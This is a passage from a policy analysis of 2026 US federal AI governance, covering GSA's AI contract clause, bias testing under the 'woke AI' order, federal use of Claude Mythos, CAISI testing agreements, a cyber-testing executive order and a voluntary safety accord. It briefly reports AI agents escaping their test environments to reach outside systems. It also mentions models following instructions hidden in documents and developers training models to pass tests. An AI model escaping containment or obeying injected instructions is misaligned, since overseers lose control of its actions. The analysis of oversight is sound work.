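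GSA published a second draft on June 17, held a public listening session in July, and received more than 75 comments over the summer. The Professional Services Council (PSC), a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower license and the protection of sellers' own intellectual property. But PSC (2026) said that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, could not realistically meet the duties the draft passed down to them. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, according to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026).

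### The clause now in force

GSA issued the final text of the clause as a class deviation, which changes its purchasing rules without a full rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers could use the clause before its October 19 effective date and may add it to existing contracts. The clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, which has no date. GSA planned to add the clause to the schedule on November 6 as part of Refresh 34, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

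| | March 6 draft | June 17 draft | October clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All contracts for AI capabilities | Language models that process government data, except in common commercial products or where incidental | Language models the government is buying, including those in document and productivity tools |
| License | Any lawful government purpose | The contract's purposes and the product's commercial features | No reported change from June |
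| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Sellers must "maximize" use of US-controlled models | Some exemptions for open-source components and fully open models |
| Political bias | List of principles, with diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma | Principles without that example | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension | Until the seller fixes the problem | Until the seller fixes the problem | At any time |
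| Seller's liability for the cost of removing the AI | No cap | Capped, after notice and a chance to fix the problem | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The most important change for developers is to the agency's license. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June draft limited the license to the work defined in the contract and to commercially available features. The March license included a ban on refusals, which would fit poorly with a license that covers only the product's ordinary features.

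The clause still overrides conflicting terms of service, but in the tracking example, the agency would now have to show that the usage policy contradicted something in the clause or the contract. It would have little basis for demanding location histories if it had bought the model to draft letters, though its position would be less clear if the contract was for investigations.

Civilian agencies have moved away from "any lawful use", while the Defense Department has made it a standard demand. GSA buys mostly commercial products from companies that can refuse to sell, and it heard from many of them before finalizing its contract terms. Hegseth set the military's policy in a memorandum without seeking public comment.

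The wider scope also partly closes a gap in OMB's purchasing rules, which exclude common commercial products with embedded AI. The clause can now cover a frontier model inside an office suite if the model is a material feature of the purchase. But it no longer applies to AI that a contractor uses only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. For example, a consultant could use a model to analyze an agency's problem and deliver a report without the clause applying.

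The clause still requires the seller to report any "material" weakening of guardrails within seven days. This may be its most useful safety provision, but the seller decides what counts as material.

### The order against "woke AI"

The clause's terms on bias come from Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which Trump signed in July 2025. The order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first is truth-seeking, which means a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means it should not manipulate its answers to favor dogmas, and the order classes diversity, equity and inclusion as one.

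On December 11, 2025, OMB issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which explains how to apply the order. Sellers must give agencies an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar description of the system, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more, such as details of the model's training, its system prompts, and the results of bias tests.

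Most of these documents would be useful to any careful buyer, whatever their view of the order. A buyer may learn from a system card, for example, that a model often invents citations. OMB asked for developers' acceptable use policies three months before GSA proposed to override them.

OMB called compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment". The law firm Baker Botts thinks this wording could support lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages against contractors who bill the government falsely and lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf. The firm also notes that the Supreme Court has set a demanding standard for materiality, so OMB's label does not by itself establish that compliance is material.

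### How the government tests for bias

The March draft let the government run automated tests at any time on the version of a model that government users receive. The government would use its own benchmarks to look for bias, falsehoods, safety problems and "unsolicited ideological content". It would not have to show the seller the questions or the scoring method.

Keeping the test questions secret stops a developer from training its model to pass, but it also makes a bad result hard to challenge. A benchmark might compare the tone of a model's essays about politicians from both parties, but somebody has to decide how much difference is acceptable and whether the facts justify it. GSA does not appear to have published a passing score.

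The June draft required the government to explain the basis for a finding of noncompliance so the seller could fix the problem. In October, GSA removed the list of principles from the clause but kept the right to test for unsolicited ideological content. Sellers must still document, on request, how they test for compliance with the principles.

Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar, reacted to the removal with "Hallelujah" and said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that the government should test models for bias, but that she didn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She worried that officials could call a subject ideological and then refuse to work with a company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought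 the final wording left some room for political pressure, but less than the drafts had.

### Why neutrality is a different condition from safety

A safety condition concerns harm that a model could cause or allow, such as helping with a cyberattack or deleting files it should have left alone. People may disagree about how much risk to accept, but they can usually agree on whether the model deleted the files. Ideological neutrality concerns the viewpoint of an answer, and reviewers may disagree about what a neutral answer would be, so a new administration could keep the same wording and reach the opposite conclusion about the same model.

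The truth-seeking principle is closer to a safety requirement, because a model that invents facts is dangerous in a benefits office and one that admits uncertainty is easier to supervise. But a model can meet both principles and still leak data or follow a malicious instruction hidden in a document.

GSA's March draft also treated safety failures and neutrality failures differently. A seller had to report a change that weakened the model's safety guardrails, and the government could suspend the system. Only a failure to follow the unbiased AI principles made the seller liable for the cost of removing the system. If sellers respond to financial penalties, they would have had more reason to spend on neutrality tests than on safety tests.

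### From a purchase to a documented review

The clause can give an agency the information it needs for a use-case review, but the agency still has to carry out the review. Suppose Veterans Affairs buys a chat assistant, and a benefits office wants it to read disability claims and recommend a rating for each. The steps in this example follow from the rules.

The contract must cover the task, and an official must authorize the system to operate with veterans' records. The office then asks the seller for the system card and known limitations. Because OMB presumes that AI used in benefit decisions is high-impact, the office must either follow the minimum practices or record why the presumption does not apply.

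If an agency follows the use-case checks for an AI assistant that helps with claims, staff write an impact assessment that describes the purpose, the data, the costs and the likely failures. They might test the assistant on several hundred old claims that experienced staff have already decided, and check whether it makes more mistakes on claims involving certain conditions, such as mental illness. Someone outside the project reviews the results. A named official then signs to accept the remaining risk, and the agency lists the application in its public inventory. If the seller later reports that a new model gives less truthful answers, the agency has a reason to repeat the test on the old claims.

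The process is much weaker if the agency bought the assistant to draft letters and an employee then starts pasting in claims and asking for a rating, because nothing prompts the office to begin an assessment.

In January 2026, the Veterans Affairs inspector general warned that the Veterans Health Administration had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI, although clinicians could use two general-purpose chat tools with patients' information. The officials who authorized the tools had not coordinated with the department's National Center for Patient Safety. The warning, issued less than three months before the April deadline for OMB's minimum practices, did not show that a chatbot had injured anyone, but it did show that the department had put the tools into clinical use before it had a reliable way to detect such injuries.

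GAO's audits suggest that outsiders should also treat the public inventories with caution. In a December 2023 report, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate entries in the inventories of 15 of the 20 agencies that had submitted one. Agencies have since had more practice, but they also have far more applications to record. In *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), GAO found that 11 agencies reported 571 AI applications in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Their generative AI applications rose from 32 to 282 over the same period, before the one-dollar deals.

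These totals count applications, so a department-wide chat assistant may add no more to them than a small image classifier in one laboratory.

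## April to December 2026: government testing of models and the new voluntary commitments

GSA's clause sets a seller's obligations after an agency buys a model. In the same months, the White House was working out how much the government should learn about the most powerful models before their release. The question became urgent in early April 2026, when Anthropic gave a limited group of organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. By December the government had testing agreements with five developers, an executive order on models with advanced cyber skills, and a voluntary safety accord with six companies. As far as their published terms show, none of these requires an agency to wait for test results before using a model.

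### Federal access to Claude Mythos

Agencies had good reason to want Mythos. A model that can find and exploit software flaws helps attackers, but defenders who use it first can fix those flaws. Anthropic reportedly briefed federal agencies on the model before the limited release. The company later expanded access to more companies and to partners in other countries under a program called Project Glasswing, according to Defense One (2026).

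In April, Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, emailed Cabinet departments that OMB was setting up protections so their agencies could begin using a version of Mythos. The Miami Herald published Bloomberg's report of the email as *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*. Barbaccia gave no timeline or list of agencies but promised details "in the coming weeks", according to *White House Moves to Deploy Mythos Amid Legal Feud With Anthropic*. He also wrote that the administration was discussing safeguards with industry and intelligence partners for "potentially releasing a modified version of the model".

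OMB then played down the email. It was not planning to change policy on access, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026). The two accounts are compatible because OMB could prepare safeguards without granting access. But Defense One reported that several senior technology officials were still frustrated in June that the White House had given them no guidance on adopting the model.

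The National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were reportedly already using Mythos while the government was still trying to keep Anthropic out of federal systems. The March injunction left NASA, a civilian agency, free to do so. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, where the exclusion still applied, so it would probably have needed an exemption, and none appears to be public. In late April, the White House was also reportedly drafting guidance that would let agencies adopt Mythos despite the designation.

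If the reports are right, NSA officials presumably thought the model's usefulness outweighed the risk of sabotage that the Pentagon was describing in court.

It is unclear who reviewed Mythos before these agencies used it. OMB's use-case review might not apply to an agency that scans its own software for flaws, because the output is not used to decide anyone's benefits or rights. The main risk is that the model attacks something outside its assignment, and only a model evaluation would give much warning of that.

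### CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI

On May 5, CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing frontier models, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

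A day earlier, The New York Times had reported that the White House was considering a working group to oversee tests of powerful models before release. In *White House working group on AI*, Hardin (2026) reports that Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, took this as an admission that large technology companies cannot regulate themselves. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called the new agreements a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

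CAISI evaluates models before their public release and can assess them again after deployment. It tests their capabilities and the implications for national security. Developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. A commercial model may refuse to write an attack program that it is able to write, so testers learn more about its abilities when it doesn't refuse. These versions are much less useful for measuring how the finished product behaves, such as how often it invents a citation or follows an instruction hidden in a document.

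As CAISI and the press have described the agreements, they provide for access and research, and CAISI has no power to delay a model's release or make the developer fix it after a poor test result. Agencies also do not have to consult CAISI before deploying a model. The Defense Department announced its classified agreements with Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which owns xAI, on May 1, four days before CAISI announced its agreements with the same three suppliers.

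A developer might still delay a model's release if CAISI warned of a serious danger, and an agency that heard about the warning might decide not to buy the model. Both responses depend on CAISI's reputation and on who sees its results.

CAISI's position got worse during the year. Chris Fall became its director in the spring, after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the job within four days. By November the "tiny" center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. It also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

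Testers who report to the White House may find it harder to deliver unwelcome results, because the White House promotes AI adoption. It may just want to hear about dangerous models sooner. The loss from ending publication is more certain, because an official choosing a model in late 2026 has no new public findings from CAISI like those of 2024 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

### The June executive order

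Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting top AI executives. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers cybersecurity but not other risks from AI, such as biological weapons or unreliable answers.

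Half of the order concerns defense. Within 30 days, officials had to prioritize protecting military, national security and civilian systems. The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The Department of Homeland Security had to help agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals get security tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate".

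The other half concerns testing, and gave officials 60 days to set up a procedure:

1. The government develops a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development meets that threshold.
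4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government may together choose the partners who get the model early, so that they can strengthen their defenses.

The May draft had allowed up to 90 days of government access, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A month is probably enough time to run a prepared benchmark but little time to investigate a surprising result.

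Every step by the developer is voluntary. Trump stated that nothing in the testing section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), wrote that the order is voluntary in form but builds "significant institutional architecture". That is a fair reading, because Congress could later make the same procedure compulsory, and a company that wants federal contracts may already find it hard to decline to take part.

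The procedure also gives the NSA a larger role than it had under Biden, who made CAISI's predecessor the main contact for voluntary testing. The NSA director now decides which models matter most, and the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is one of several bodies that officials consult. BGR found that the May draft had not given the commerce secretary even a consulting role. The NSA knows more than any civilian agency about how attackers work. But nobody outside government can check a classified threshold, and the NSA reportedly used Mythos while also being responsible for judging similar models.

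Two days after the order, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said he worried about the "cyber weapons" that companies were releasing, such as Mythos. He said developers had to be "careful and thoughtful" (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). Michael had spent the winter arguing that no supplier should restrict lawful military uses of its model. The two views are consistent if he wants developers to keep dangerous abilities from adversaries but not from the military. But a model trained to refuse requests for attack code will also refuse a military cyber unit, unless the developer builds a separate version for it.

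### The unpublished framework

The testing procedure was due by August 1. Over the summer, AI agents from several developers left their test environments and reached outside systems, which increased pressure on the government to respond. On August 4 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the meeting produced a new voluntary framework. Its timing and subject suggest that it was the one Trump had ordered in June.

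The White House did not publish its framework for testing AI models. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) reported that it was still unavailable more than a month later, and *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that Democrats in Congress were still pressing for it on October 6.

Lawmakers had already criticized the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" in August, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). The criticism has some support. The White House shelved an order and signed nearly the same one days later. OMB announced preparations for Mythos and then left technology officials without guidance, and CAISI changed directors within a week. However, the June order assigned duties and deadlines to named officials, and the framework arrived almost on time.

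The government has sound reasons to keep some of the process secret. As with GSA's bias tests, secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass. An adversary could also learn from the benchmark which attacks the NSA considers most serious. But these reasons do not explain why the government could not publish the steps of the procedure, the obligations that companies accept, or what happens after a worrying result. Nolan reported that smaller AI developers were unhappy about the secrecy. They may have to plan for a process whose terms their larger competitors discussed with the White House.

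Tucker also reported that large technology companies were proposing ways to keep winning federal contracts, so the talks may have covered government purchases as well as public releases. In a republished version of the same article, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026), Tucker wrote that the process could influence how people use advanced AI as well as how companies develop it. Without the text of the commitments, outsiders cannot tell whether a model's test results reach the agencies that buy it.

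### The September accord and its deadlines

On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed a two-page accord with Trump at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

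The accord creates no legal duty. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Trump also argued that outsiders find it very hard to examine such complex models, although the accord relies on outside auditors. Basu (2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thought that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

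According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the signatories accepted that over time it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Congress showed little sign of doing so. On the day of the signing, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but did not promise legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

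Trump signed another executive order that day, directing agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order kept the existing legal definition of AI, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), and gave the president's science adviser until November 28 to propose a new one. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, expects the new term to complicate governance staff's work. Since the definition is the same, OMB's rules should still cover the same systems.

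The accord set no dates, but a White House task force agreed on some with the six companies on December 3. The task force had adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. By December 31, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have held a meeting of the independent board committee.

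These dates make it easier to check whether a company has kept its word, but they are mostly deadlines for starting work. A company has to hire an auditor by December 31 but has no deadline for finishing the audit. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that there is also no deadline for fully implementing the safeguards, no penalty for missing a date, and no definition of the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor. Each company chooses its own auditor and writes its own minimum standards, so two companies could both comply while holding their models to very different levels of safety.

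Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and Emil Michael is a vice chair. Michael knows the government's needs as a customer better than most officials. But the Defense Department wants new models within 30 days of their release, so he may not welcome safety controls that delay them.

### Which models the measures cover

For agencies, the models they already run matter at least as much as new releases, which have been the focus of much of the public debate. The models in use include versions that developers adapt for government customers and never release to the public.

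| Measure | New models | Models agencies already use | Power to stop a deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements (May) | Tests before public release, with five developers | CAISI may assess models after deployment | None announced |
| Executive Order 14409 (June) | Models under development with advanced cyber skills, if the developer takes part | Testing procedure does not cover them | None |
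| White House framework (August) | Voluntary testing, terms unpublished | Unknown | None known |
| Accord (September) | Company controls during training | Company controls during deployment | Left to the company |

The June order did not require an agency already using a capable model to submit it for testing. If the developer later supplies a stronger version, the government may get to examine that version first, but the results need not go to the agency's authorizing official. CAISI's agreements are broader because they allow assessment after deployment, so CAISI could in principle test the Gemini and Grok models that the Defense Department offers on GenAI.mil. There is no public evidence that it has done so for an agency.

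The testing procedures fit government versions of models poorly because they are timed to releases that such versions may not have. CAISI runs its early tests before a public release, and the NSA runs its tests before a release to trusted partners. Claude Gov had neither kind of release before the Defense Department began using it in 2025. A developer could still offer a government version for testing, and CAISI's practice of examining models with weakened safeguards would suit a version that refuses fewer requests. Testing only the commercial model would miss whatever the developer changed for the government.

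The accord has the broadest wording, since it covers the companies' models "during training and deployment" and makes no exception for government customers. But a company may be unable to keep its promise on an isolated military network, because it cannot see how the military uses the model. An auditor could check how Anthropic trained and tested Claude Gov before delivery, but would need the department's help, and probably a security clearance, to find out whether the monitoring worked afterward. OpenAI is better able to keep its promise if, as it says, it runs its own safeguards on the Pentagon's classified cloud.

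The accord also leaves out several companies that agencies depend on. Of the eight suppliers that the Defense Department cleared for classified networks in May, it covers Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, but Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Reflection have not signed. Microsoft and Amazon host other companies' models for agencies, so they may hold usage records that the developers cannot see. In the minimum standards due on January 31, the six companies could address both gaps by stating whether their controls apply to government versions of their models and what they will ask of the firms that host them.
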